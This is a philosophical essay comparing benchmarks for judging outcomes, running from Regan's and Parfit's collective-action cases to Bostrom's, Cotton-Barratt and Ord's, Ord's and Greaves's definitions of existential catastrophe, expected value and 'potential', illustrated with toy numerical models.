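Suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has done the best he could, because pushing alone would have lowered the value from 6 to 0. Each has therefore satisfied *act-utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right if none of the agent's alternatives would have had better consequences. But if both had pushed, they would have achieved a future worth 10.

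They would also satisfy act-utilitarianism if they both pushed. Regan argued that whenever a group produces the best results it can, each member has done the best possible given what the others did. But every member can do this while the group produces worse results than it could have. We therefore can't infer how much value people produced from the fact that they all acted rightly in the act-utilitarian sense.

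J. L. Mackie had argued that rational people of goodwill, each aware of the other's rationality, would simply push. Regan agreed that pushing is obvious in some sense, but denied that act-utilitarianism explains why, because if Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, act-utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either.

We also cannot rely on the symmetry of their positions. In another of Regan's cases, the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. If we insist that two people in identical positions must do the same thing, we will tell both to push and get 3. The best result requires only one of them to push, and nothing in their situation determines which one.

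Telling each person to do his part in the pattern that would be best for everyone can lead to a bad result when some people don't comply. In the original case, Whiff and Poof get 10 if both follow this rule. But if Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't, they get 0, when they would have got 6 if neither had pushed. Regan wanted a theory that avoids both failures. Its followers, whether one person, a few or everybody, should produce the best results they can together, given how everyone else behaves. In his theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does his part in the best plan that group can follow, given how non-members behave.

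This makes the agent index depend on who is willing to co-operate. If both Whiff and Poof are co-operators, they should aim for 10. If only Whiff is, the best he can achieve depends on what Poof does. It is 6 if Poof does not push his button.

### Whether "we" have options or duties

In *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, Parfit (1988) thought that Regan's elaborate theory was unnecessary. Act-utilitarians could keep their account of what each person should do and add a sentence about what people should do together. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly, but together they act wrongly because they could have produced a better result. Parfit credited Jackson's essay *Group Morality* with the idea that the pair had an alternative that neither had alone.

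In Parfit's view, each person could act rightly and both together act wrongly without contradiction, because some properties of groups differ from those of their members. If each of us is old, we can't together be young, but if each of us is weak, we may together be strong. He thought that rightness in light of all the facts could be like strength. But he thought only individuals can deserve blame, so if each is blameless, the group can't be to blame, even when it has acted wrongly in this sense.

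Parfit thought that, in deciding how to act, individuals need only consider what each of them should do on the evidence. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push if *p* is above 37.5%. Even if Whiff is completely uncertain about Poof and sets *p* at 50%, pushing has the higher expected value, by 5 to 3. Each is also likely to expect the other to aim for the unique best result, since it is the obvious choice. They can still go wrong, for example if a credible joker has told each of them that the other won't push.

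This answers a practical worry about act-utilitarianism by explaining how two individuals could often reach 10 without any theory of group duties. However, it doesn't show that the benchmark for Whiff and Poof should be 6.

Parfit compared outcomes to heights on a map. When neither pushes, Whiff and Poof are on a lower peak, where any step by one person alone leads downhill. Firing squads and other cases with more participants than necessary are more like a flat valley. If two men shoot someone at once and either shot would kill, neither man could have saved the victim by holding his fire. Nothing was lost compared with what either could have achieved alone, but together they could have saved a life. A benchmark for individuals can therefore miss a loss even where co-operating would have carried no risk.

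Parfit had once treated ignoring what we do together as a mistake in moral reasoning. In the draft he withdrew this view and held that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He also allowed that it might make no sense to treat a group as a moral agent. In that case, he thought, act-utilitarianism could not be faulted because it does not specify what the group should do.

Later philosophers have disagreed about which groups can have duties. Stephanie Collins argues that a group can have duties only if it has a procedure for making collective decisions. If strangers on a beach could save a swimmer only by working together, she holds that each of them has a duty to take steps towards organising a rescue. Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that unorganised people can hold a duty jointly if they can see that a collective option is available and reason about their own parts in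 it. Humanity has no decision procedure that covers everyone, so on Collins's view it has no duty to choose the best future, though individuals and states may have duties to build institutions that could choose it.

The question remains open. In a 2024 collection of preprints from the Institute for Futures Studies, Vuko Andrić discusses how individual duties might ground collective ones. Hayward, in *Doing Our "Best"?*, argues that utilitarians should treat individual reasons and "team-reasons" as equally fundamental, because altruists who follow individual reasons often produce worse results than those who follow collective ones.

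A benchmark requires only a combination of individual acts that would produce the result, not a group that has duties. A rescue that strangers could have carried out is better than a drowning, and we can measure the difference without deciding whether the strangers together were a moral agent. Collins's argument matters when someone moves from "a better future was available to humanity" to "humanity ought to have chosen it".

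### Humanity's 70 and one bloc's 50

In 2012 Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith proposed a schema for claims about feasibility: it is feasible for an agent X to do φ to bring about an outcome O in a context Z. On this schema, calling the future worth 70 "feasible" is incomplete without naming an agent. Before the seizure, it is feasible for both blocs to adopt the hedge to bring about that future. This claim becomes false if we replace "both blocs" with "one bloc", since one bloc can't adopt the hedge for both, or if we change the context to a time after the seizure.

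Let *a* be the conduct of one bloc and *b* the conduct of the other, and let V(*a*, *b*) be the expected value of the result. The joint benchmark is the highest value of V(*a*, *b*) when both can vary. The benchmark for the first bloc is the highest value when only *a* can vary and *b* stays at *b*\*, what the other bloc will in fact do. So

max over *a* of V(*a*, *b*\*) ≤ max over *a* and *b* of V(*a*, *b*).

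Here the left-hand side is 50 and the right-hand side is 70. Letting both choices vary can't make the best result worse, since the blocs could always keep *b* at *b*\*. The two values are equal only if the other bloc is already doing its part in some best joint course.

The formula assumes that the first bloc has no influence over the second. If it does, we need to hold fixed how the second would respond to each of the first's moves. Regan defined an agent's situation this way, to include the dispositions of anyone the agent can influence. Suppose the first bloc could offer a treaty to hedge, with a 25% chance that the second would accept and keep it, and that a refusal would do no harm. The first bloc's benchmark would rise from 50 to 55. If the second were certain to accept and keep the treaty, the benchmark would rise to 70, which is as much as both blocs could achieve together.

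Suppose instead that each bloc does the best it can given the other's conduct, and the future is worth 50. Each government has reached 100% of what it could have achieved, but the two together have reached only 71% of the joint benchmark. Neither government caused the missing 20, in the sense that neither could have recovered it alone. Whiff and Poof are in the same position when neither pushes, since each reaches 100% and the pair reaches 60%.

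The right figure for judging or advising a single bloc is therefore 50. The actual future is worth 30, which is 20 less than the bloc that seized control could have secured with its rival's attitude unchanged. Judging that bloc against 70 would hold it responsible for co-operation that it may have had no way to obtain.

The joint figure is more useful for people who can change the relationship between the blocs, such as those designing a treaty or a shared institution. If the blocs would otherwise reach 50, effective co-operation is worth at most 20, just as perfect information about the plans was worth at most 30. A treaty isn't worth having if delay and compromise would lose more than 20, however well the blocs keep to it.

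Using the joint figure to decide what to do can be dangerous for a single bloc. Suppose a bloc can secure a future worth 50 by going its own way, whatever the other bloc does, but the future will be worth only 10 if it carries out its half of the hedge alone. It should begin the hedge only if the other bloc is more than two-thirds likely to do its part. Below that, aiming for the best humanity could do gives a future with an expected value of less than the 50 the bloc could secure by itself.

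Even the joint figure depends on how the dispute about Professor Procrastinate is settled. Suppose both blocs could sign a treaty and keep it, which would lead to a future worth 70. If they signed, however, they would later break it, and the future would be worth 45. If they don't sign, it will be worth 50. A possibilist about the pair sets the benchmark at 70, because they could sign and keep the treaty. An actualist sets it at 50, because the better choice today is not to sign. A securitist will ask whether any resolution the blocs could make now, perhaps one with inspectors and penalties, would make them keep the treaty.

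If the signatories' grandchildren would be the ones to break the treaty, possibilism about individuals no longer supports the figure of 70. Possibilists don't let Procrastinate treat her own later neglect as fixed, but they let her adviser do so, because the adviser doesn't control it. The signatories likewise don't control what their grandchildren do, so a possibilist could accept 50 as the best the signatories can achieve. To get 70, we have to count the grandchildren among the agents, so that "humanity" includes every generation whose co-operation the treaty needs.

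## From lost potential to lost expected value, 2002 to 2015

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) was concerned with a much larger group than the treaty's signatories and their grandchildren. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gave the definition that Greaves thinks is probably the most cited, on which an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". An existential catastrophe occurs if the threatened outcome happens.

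Bostrom gave no separate definition of "potential", but we can see how he used the word from the outcomes he counted as destroying it.

### Four ways to lose a future

In 2002 Bostrom named four kinds of existential disaster, borrowing from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, humans survive but never become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with greatly enhanced abilities and lifespans. In a *shriek*, they become posthuman but realize only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, the things we value decline slowly and irrevocably until they disappear or exist at only a tiny fraction of the level that was achievable.

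By 2013 he had replaced these with four classes based on *technological maturity*, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A disaster kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable global regime blocks new technology |
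| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them | Hostile aliens attack |

The two lists don't match class by class. A wasteful race to colonise space counted as a whimper in 2002 and as a flawed realisation in 2013. Conquest by aliens moved from the whimpers to subsequent ruination.

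Bostrom pointed out that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas the other two classes require a judgement of value. An outcome is "dismally" flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised, so we need a benchmark to identify one, but not to identify premature extinction. Bostrom counted premature extinction as an existential catastrophe even on theories of value that make it relatively benign. He accepted that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

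### Whose potential, from when and for how long

The potential in Bostrom's definition belongs to Earth-originating intelligent life, which he also called "humanity". Under his definition, it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, but permanently ruling out all such change might be one. The agent index is therefore as wide as possible, covering every generation and whatever succeeds our species.

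No such agent ever makes a decision, and Bostrom's advice was meant for a smaller one. He argued in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that we can affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He added that the extent of this power "depends on how we define 'we'". So a future can fall far short of humanity's potential even if none of the people Bostrom was advising could have done much about it.

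He also considered measuring desirability in a way that gives special weight to people now alive. By that standard, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world would be a major existential risk if it took eighty years, since almost everyone alive today would die first. Bostrom left open whether to adopt this standard. The 2013 article assumes that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs, and in it he called a delay of several million years "brief".

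Bostrom compared flawed futures with what people could have achieved, but he did not give a time index, the date from which to measure what was achievable. Suppose we apply his definition to the two blocs after one of them has seized control. Their future, worth 30, is 75% of the best humanity could achieve from then on, which is hardly dismal. But it is only 30% of the best that, in hindsight, humanity could have achieved from a moment before the seizure, and that might count as dismal.

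Bostrom's "technological arrest" crunch makes the problem worse. In this scenario, the transition to posthumanity proves so difficult that we never complete it. No event destroys anything, and if the transition was always impossible, it is unclear what potential humanity had to lose. The 2013 wording helps because technological maturity depends on what is feasible, so a civilisation that stops at a true physical limit has reached maturity, while one that stops far below it has stagnated. But a civilisation can stagnate without suffering a setback, so Bostrom's benchmark can't simply be whatever humanity was on course to achieve.

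Bostrom paid more attention to permanence. He thought that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but not an existential disaster, since humanity could eventually recover. By his 2013 definition, a flaw is "irremediable" if nobody can feasibly fix it later. He did not require a good future to last for ever, though. He counted it as an existential success if humanity realised a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out because the universe could no longer support life.

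Bostrom judged risks by the evidence available beforehand. Some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but he still held that the test had been an existential risk. He seems to have judged outcomes, however, by their actual value. In one of his examples, a reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants, and everybody agrees on a choice. Bostrom saw an existential risk even here, because the future that looks best at the time might be dismally flawed.

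### What would have happened and what could have

Bostrom's calculation of the loss from an existential catastrophe combines two different quantities. He wrote that we must consider how much value would come to exist without the catastrophe, but then estimated how much could exist. If Earth can support a billion people at any time for another billion years, there is room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. He concluded that the expected loss is greater than the value of that many lives.

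But humanity might avoid one catastrophe and then waste its opportunities in some other way. If it would realise only a tenth of its potential on average, the expected loss on this estimate falls to the value of 10^15 lives. Bostrom noted elsewhere in the article that the value of reducing one risk depends on the chance of ruin later. A factor of ten makes little difference to his practical conclusion that tiny reductions in existential risk are enormously valuable, because his less conservative estimates run to 10^52 lives. But it makes a large difference to a definition of existential catastrophe, which must specify whether the loss is of what humanity could have had or of what it could expect.

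### Two totalitarian regimes

In the four-page report *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tested two older definitions of existential catastrophe on two cases. They concluded that the loss should be measured against the value humanity could expect.

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. On the simple definition, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord objected that most of the damage came earlier, because once nobody could escape the regime, something was bound to kill everyone eventually.

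Bostrom's definition handles Example A, because the takeover permanently and drastically destroyed humanity's potential. Example B differs only in that humanity retains a slight chance of escape. If we deny that the takeover in Example B is an existential catastrophe, we exclude an event that we want to avoid for the same reasons as the one in Example A. If we call it an existential catastrophe and humanity later escapes, we have to say that a permanent loss turned out not to be permanent.

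Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the problem was that "potential isn't binary". The takeover in Example B greatly reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it, and a definition based only on whether potential has been permanently destroyed cannot account for that reduction.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that the takeover creates an existential risk, whether or not it is an existential catastrophe. If the regime is 90% likely to last, a permanent loss is 90% likely, and we already have ample reason to prevent it. This answer preserves the practical advice, but it means that people living under the regime couldn't know whether the catastrophe had already happened, because that would depend on whether their descendants eventually escaped.

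### The loss of a large fraction of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". "Value" here means whatever we care about, so people with different moral views can use the same definition but classify events differently.

They gave no figures, but suppose that a free humanity would achieve a future worth 100, and that life under a permanent regime is no better than extinction and so worth 0. Suppose also that there is a one in nine chance of a takeover, after which humanity would have a 10% chance of escaping. The expected value of the future is then 90. If the takeover happens, expected value falls to 10. It later falls to 0 if the regime closes the last way out, or rises to 100 if humanity escapes.

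| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change relative to the value before | Expected shortfall from 100 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 90 | 10 | −89% | 90% |
| Last chance of escape disappears | 10 | 0 | −100% | 100% |
| Humanity escapes instead | 10 | 100 | +900% | 0% |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that if the chance of escape disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. The takeover destroyed most of the expected value, and the later event destroyed most of what remained. The takeover counts as a catastrophe as soon as it happens, and it still counts as one if humanity later escapes.

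The definition is vague about how large a fraction of expected value must be lost. In January 2015, readers discussing *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* online quoted it as requiring the loss of "most" expected value, which puts the threshold at 50%. Greaves suggests that either 50% or 90% would be reasonable. The takeover loses well over 50% of expected value, but slightly less than 90%.

Expected value also requires probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord specified objective ones. One of them explained why in the online discussion, using the example of a comet that is already certain to hit the Earth when astronomers discover it. If expected value is calculated from people's own probabilities, it collapses on the day of the discovery, although the astronomers have destroyed nothing. A commenter complained that people could then keep expected value high by refusing to look for dangers.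 With objective probabilities, the discovery changes nothing, because the impact was already certain. The author admitted that it is hard to say exactly what objective probabilities are, and suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. Greaves later compared several ways of choosing the probabilities.

The new definition also drops the word "permanent". Greaves tests this with a case she calls unrealistic. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates a huge number of people whose lives consist of nothing but torture. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls as much as it would from human extinction, so this is an existential catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. A condition of permanence could exclude the case, but it would have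 to specify the date from which value is counted. The loss is permanent if we always count from the 2020s onwards, since nobody can undo the torture, but it ends in 2200 if at each later date we count only the value still to come.

### Existential eucatastrophe

If humanity escapes from the regime, expected value rises from 10 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called this an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They took "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of many fairy tales. The chance of an existential eucatastrophe is an *existential hope*, just as the chance of an existential catastrophe is an existential risk.

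They thought the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and that the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others, to the extent that they weren't inevitable. The same is generally true of passing a "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for a very improbable step on the way to an advanced civilisation. If a planet has a one in a thousand chance of passing its only filter and would then have a future worth 100, its expected value is 0.1 before the filter and 100 after it.

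Under the regime, humanity has a 10% chance of gaining 90 and a 90% chance of losing 10, so the expected change is zero. The same is true of any event if the probabilities already account for everything that might happen. To that extent, every existential catastrophe or eucatastrophe must come as a surprise, at least to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's well-informed observer.

They also wrote that people who avert specific threats are reducing existential risk, while people who try to prepare the world for whatever obstacles come are increasing existential hope. Greaves finds the link to existential hope obscure, because if the obstacles are further dangers of catastrophe, preparing for them is just an indirect way of reducing existential risk.

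She shows with a simple model that one action can often increase existential hope and reduce existential risk at once. Suppose a future is worth 100 if nations establish a lasting peace and 10 if they don't, and each outcome is equally likely. Expected value is then 55. Peace would raise it by 45 and the failure of peace would lower it by 45, a change of 82% either way, so anything that makes peace more likely does both. The symmetry disappears if peace is already 95% likely. Expected value is then 95.5, so peace would add less than 5%, while failure would remove 90%.

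### The moment just before the event

Each event in the regime's history changes the baseline for the next one. When the last chance of escape disappears, humanity loses 100% of its remaining expected value of 10. Measured against the original 90, the same loss would be only 11%, too little to count as an existential catastrophe. The percentages lost in the two catastrophes also can't be added together, because they have different baselines and would sum to 189%.

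This definition therefore compares the future after an event with what the future was worth on average just before it, whenever the event occurs. That average can be much lower than the value of the best future open to humanity. Greaves notes that an outcome which was already very likely doesn't count as a catastrophe when it occurs. Suppose the takeover had been 95% likely rather than one in nine. Expected value would have been 14.5 beforehand, and the takeover would have reduced it to 10, a loss of 31%. The regime would be just as bad and just as hard to escape, but its arrival would not be an existential catastrophe by either of her thresholds.

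In that case we can look for an earlier event that made the takeover so likely, and perhaps call that the catastrophe. But there may not have been one. For example, a civilisation might be able to reach a future worth 100 but have always been headed for one worth 10, because of complacent habits as old as the civilisation. Its expected value never falls from 10, so no existential catastrophe ever happens on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. Bostrom can count the same history as an existential catastrophe, because his "flawed realisations" include technologically mature civilisations that realise only a small fraction of what they could have achieved.

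Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed this difference. They wrote that Bostrom's definition measures humanity against "the most optimistic potential we could reach", so every missed eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They preferred their own approach because people think more naturally about events than about non-events. For example, if life never arises on a planet where it might have, it seems clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur than that an existential catastrophe lasted for billions of years.

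Greaves makes a similar distinction about space. The first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, and it might be a eucatastrophe. Never settling another planet is not an event in the ordinary sense, so we might not call it a catastrophe. But an event that made settlement much less likely could be a catastrophe.

This is a good reason to use the word "catastrophe" in a certain way, but it has no bearing on what is worth doing. A one percentage point increase in the chance that the complacent civilisation rises from 10 to 100 is worth 0.9, and so is a one percentage point decrease in the chance that another civilisation falls from 100 to 10. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would agree, since they concluded that we should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes. But someone who uses only the concept of existential catastrophe might think that a civilisation has done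 well because it never suffered one, even if it fell 90% short of what it could have achieved.

The definition also raises a question about the agent index, because expected value depends on what people are likely to do, including their likely failures, and the definition doesn't require us to ask what anyone could have done. The baseline therefore has the same weakness as the actualist benchmark in the case of the murderer who becomes less willing to do good. As the complacent civilisation's habits get worse, its expected value falls, so a later disaster counts as a smaller loss.

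### Small steps and small remainders

Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not discuss gradual losses, where much depends on what counts as one event. Suppose that expected value falls from 100 to 10 in ten steps, each of which removes the same fraction. Each step then removes about 21%, because 0.794 to the tenth power is about 0.1. Expected value goes from 100 to 79, then to 63, 50, 40 and so on. No single step removes close to half of the remaining expected value, but the ten steps together remove 90% of the original amount.

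If we treat the whole series as a single event, it is one existential catastrophe. If we divide it into two halves, each half removes 68%, so there are two. If we count each step separately, there are none. Nothing in the definition determines which count is correct, and anyone who combines the steps has to decide where the series begins, which brings back the question of the starting date.

The case is less common than it may appear, because living conditions can decline gradually without expected value doing so. If the first step made the other nine inevitable, expected value would fall by 90% at once, and the first step would be the catastrophe. Bostrom made a related point about whimpers. He thought that a posthuman civilisation might take a long time to evolve away from everything we value, but that near-term choices could make that outcome inevitable. The ten steps are a problem for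 the definition only if each is a misfortune that was not already expected.

Another difficulty is that the definition measures loss as a fraction of expected value. If a civilisation's expected value falls from 100 to 10, then to 1 and then to 0.1, it suffers three existential catastrophes of equal size by this measure, because each destroys 90% of what remained. But the first destroys 90 units of value, the second 9 and the third 0.9, so preventing the first is worth more than nine times as much as preventing the other two together. We therefore can't decide how to divide resources between catastrophes by counting them, or even by comparing the fractions they destroy.

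The fraction is more useful to people who live late in such a history. For those whose future is worth 1, a loss of 0.9 is most of what they could still hope to save, and the fact that their ancestors had more to lose doesn't affect their choices. What they have left may also be large in absolute terms. According to the forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, it is hard to imagine a real totalitarian regime so secure that someone who strictly maximised expected value would give up on an astronomically good future. Even a 1% chance of escape can be worth more than anything else such a person could pursue.

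By the same arithmetic, an event that almost nobody would notice can be a catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of a future worth 10,000 and will otherwise have one worth 10. The expected value is about 110. An event that removes the small chance and leaves a future worth 10 destroys 91% of this, although the most likely future hasn't changed. A participant in the 2015 discussion doubted that such an event should be called a catastrophe. Another answered that this was what Bostrom had in mind, since a small chance of colonising the galaxy may carry much of our expected value, and that we normally want the term to include getting stuck on a path that prevents further progress, even if billions of people have good lives on it. If that is right, both definitions count an event that closes off the best futures as a catastrophe. They differ on a civilisation that keeps the best futures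 open but never pursues them. When Ord published his own definition in 2020, he went back to the word "potential".

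## Potential as what humanity could do at its best, 2020 to 2023

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He wrote that losing this potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". Humanity might go extinct, lose civilisation and never rebuild it, or become trapped in a terrible form of civilisation.

Such a loss need not look like a catastrophe at the time. Michael Aird (2020), in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, quotes Ord's view that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, merely locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compared this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the choice may have catastrophic effects later. Under the 2015 definition, however,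 a lock-in that was always certain would not be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy no expected value.

Ord chose not to define exactly how the futures open to humanity determine its potential. Potential can't just be the set of those futures, because the set includes terrible ones that nobody would mind losing. In a note that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes, he described two possible measures. The simpler one is "the value of the best future open to us", which we can call the *best-case value*. The other is "the expected value of our future assuming we followed the best possible policy", which takes account of how difficult each future is to achieve. This is the best-policy value for humanity as a whole.

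Before the seizure, the best-case value of the two blocs' future is 100, which they get if they commit to a plan and it turns out to be right. Their best-policy value is 70, from the hedge, because nobody can check the engineering fact in time. Adding the reckless option Z raises the best-case value to 160 but leaves the best-policy value at 70. Reaching the best-case value takes good luck as well as good conduct. With Z, the best-case value is also higher than the average of the best results in hindsight, which was 130, because it is the result in the most favourable state of the world alone.

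In a 2019 talk about the book, Ord described our potential as what we could achieve if we survive the present period of danger and "continue striving for a better world". This description is closer to best-policy value because it assumes effort but not luck, though one phrase from a talk isn't enough to establish the definition.

### The best future still possible

Greaves examined both measures in 2023. She assumed that best-case value can never rise, because an impossible future can't become possible later, but that it might fall. For example, if you skip a party, you may lose the future in which you spend your life with the soulmate you would have met there.

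Greaves then doubted that best-case value ever falls. You could still meet the same person in some other way. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If no future ever becomes strictly impossible, nothing can reduce best-case value, and no event would count as an existential catastrophe.

We could count only realistic possibilities. Greaves replies that whether a possibility is realistic must depend on its probability, and that this naturally leads to expected value. But we could use probabilities in other ways, such as defining potential as the highest value that humanity has at least a one in a thousand chance of reaching. This would exclude the quantum fluctuations without averaging over all outcomes.

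It would not help with Greaves's other case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity goes extinct, with about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0. The best-case value is still 100 after the takeover, although humanity will probably get nothing. Greaves thinks the takeover is clearly an existential catastrophe, so potential in this sense is the wrong measure in her view.

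Raising the cut-off from one in a thousand to 2% would give the right answer for this regime. But if the chance of escape were 3%, the same takeover would count as destroying no potential. Any cut-off has this problem, because it ignores changes in probability that don't cross it.

Ord seems to have wanted to include such regimes. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he said that the destruction of our potential includes cases where "there remains some remote chance of recovery". This is hard to reconcile with best-case value unless futures with only a remote chance do not count as open.

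### Best conduct after a takeover

Greaves also rejects the proposal to define potential as expected value given that humanity follows the best possible course. She argues that this assumption excludes many of the catastrophes people fear, including permanent global dictatorships, because they involve humanity not acting as well as possible.

This is right if we assume the best conduct throughout. But to measure what a takeover would destroy, we can suppose that it has already happened, however badly people acted beforehand, and assume the best conduct only from then on. Ord's note similarly compares best-case value before and after a loss, using the best future humanity could previously reach and the best one that remains. In the blocs' case, best-policy value falls from 70 before the seizure to 40 after it, a loss of 43%. If even the best resistance would have only a 1% chance of ending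 Greaves's dictatorship, best-policy value falls from 100 to 1, so the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe on this measure after all.

Her objection still applies to estimates of how likely a takeover is. If we assumed the best conduct there too, the probability would be zero whenever good conduct could prevent a takeover, and the danger would seem to vanish. Anyone who uses best-policy value therefore has to estimate the probability of a takeover from how people are likely to act, and the loss it causes from the best they could do before and after it.

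The reason escape is unlikely also matters. Suppose the best plan for an uprising would succeed 30% of the time, but the resistance has only a one in thirty chance of uniting behind it. The chance of escape is again 1%, so the expected value of the future is 1. But best-policy value is 30, because the resistance could unite. By that measure, the takeover has destroyed 70% of humanity's potential, which may be too little to count as an existential catastrophe for Ord, who wrote that "very little remains" after one.

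### Could the dictators resign?

These figures take the dictators' conduct as given, but the dictators could resign. A commenter on *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* quotes a passage in which Ord measures this potential by what people could accomplish through "the combined actions of each and every human", which, taken literally, includes the dictators.

Suppose the rulers could dismantle the regime, and the future would then be worth 95. If "humanity" includes them, the takeover lowers best-policy value only from 100 to 95, however unlikely they are to give up power. If we treat their conduct as a fixed circumstance, best-policy value falls to 1. Possibilism can't settle which figure is right, because it counts everything an agent could do without specifying who the agent is.

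*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* raises a related worry while asking whether it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently disempowered humanity. If a future's openness doesn't depend on its probability, very good but very unlikely futures may count as open. The problem is worse in this case because Ord said that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. If the AI systems were moral agents, any good they could choose to do would be part of humanity's potential, even if they would never choose to do it.

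If we exclude the dictators from "humanity" both before and after the takeover, and nobody else could have stopped them, then best-policy value was already 1 and the takeover destroyed nothing. To get a fall from 100 to 1, we have to include them beforehand and exclude them afterwards. This has some justification, because laws and institutions might have restrained the future dictators before they took over, whereas afterwards perhaps nobody can influence them. But the two figures then describe the options of different groups, and part of the fall comes from the change of group.

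Alternatively, we can include everyone in "humanity" and count only the damage that universal goodwill couldn't repair. Some takeovers would still count. In the blocs' example, the best humanity could achieve after the seizure was 40 even if everyone cooperated from then on, so those in power couldn't restore the original 70 by resigning. A regime whose automated enforcement nobody can switch off would also do lasting damage. But a dictatorship that lasts only because its leaders want it to would leave humanity's potential almost intact. This is an odd result for Ord, who used "a world in chains" under a regime "determined to perpetuate itself" as one of his main examples of an existential catastrophe.

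### How the two values change over time

Greaves concluded that, on the best understanding of "potential", definitions based on potential are equivalent to definitions based on expected value. Her conclusion depends on rejecting best-policy value as a measure of potential. If it is a workable measure, the definitions are not equivalent, because best-policy value and expected value change differently over time.

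To compare them, we need one body of evidence that only grows, so that nobody forgets anything and we don't switch from one person's evidence to another's. We also have to count all value from one fixed date, or the total would fall just because people had already enjoyed part of it.

Let V be the value that humanity's actual conduct will produce. Write E₀ for an expectation on today's evidence and E₁ for one on the evidence at some later date. Then

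E₀[E₁[V]] = E₀[V].

As with humanity's chance of escaping the regime in the 2015 example, expected value may rise or fall, but its average change is zero.

Now let B₀ be best-policy value today and B₁ best-policy value at the later date. The best policy consists of taking the best action now and acting as well as possible afterwards, so

B₀ = max over *a* of E₀[B₁, if people do *a*].

What people actually do is one of the available actions, so on average it can't leave them with more than the best action would. Therefore

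E₀[B₁] ≤ B₀.

The two sides are equal only if every action people might take is a best one. If there is any chance of a mistake, best-policy value should fall on average. This assumes that the people acting have no relevant knowledge that the evidence leaves out. The engineers who knew more about plan X, for example, could do better than the best policy based on everyone else's evidence. In probability theory, expected value is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected change is zero, and best-policy value is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected change is zero or negative.

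Suppose the seizure has a probability of one half. Given how the blocs are likely to act, the future will be worth 30 after a seizure and 60 without one. If they acted as well as possible, the figures would be 40 and 70, and they could avoid the seizure.

| | Today | After a seizure | If there is no seizure | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 45 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Best-policy value | 70 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
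| Difference | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Expected value starts at 45 and either rises or falls by 15, so its average change is zero. Best-policy value starts at 70 and either falls by 30 or stays the same, so it falls by 15 on average.

The difference of 25 at the start is the 15 that the blocs lose on average through the possible seizure, plus the 10 they lose by governing worse than they could, whether or not there has been a seizure. When no decisions are left to make, best-policy value is the value that resulted. So the difference between best-policy value and expected value is always the total that people can expect to lose through their own mistakes, including those they haven't made yet.

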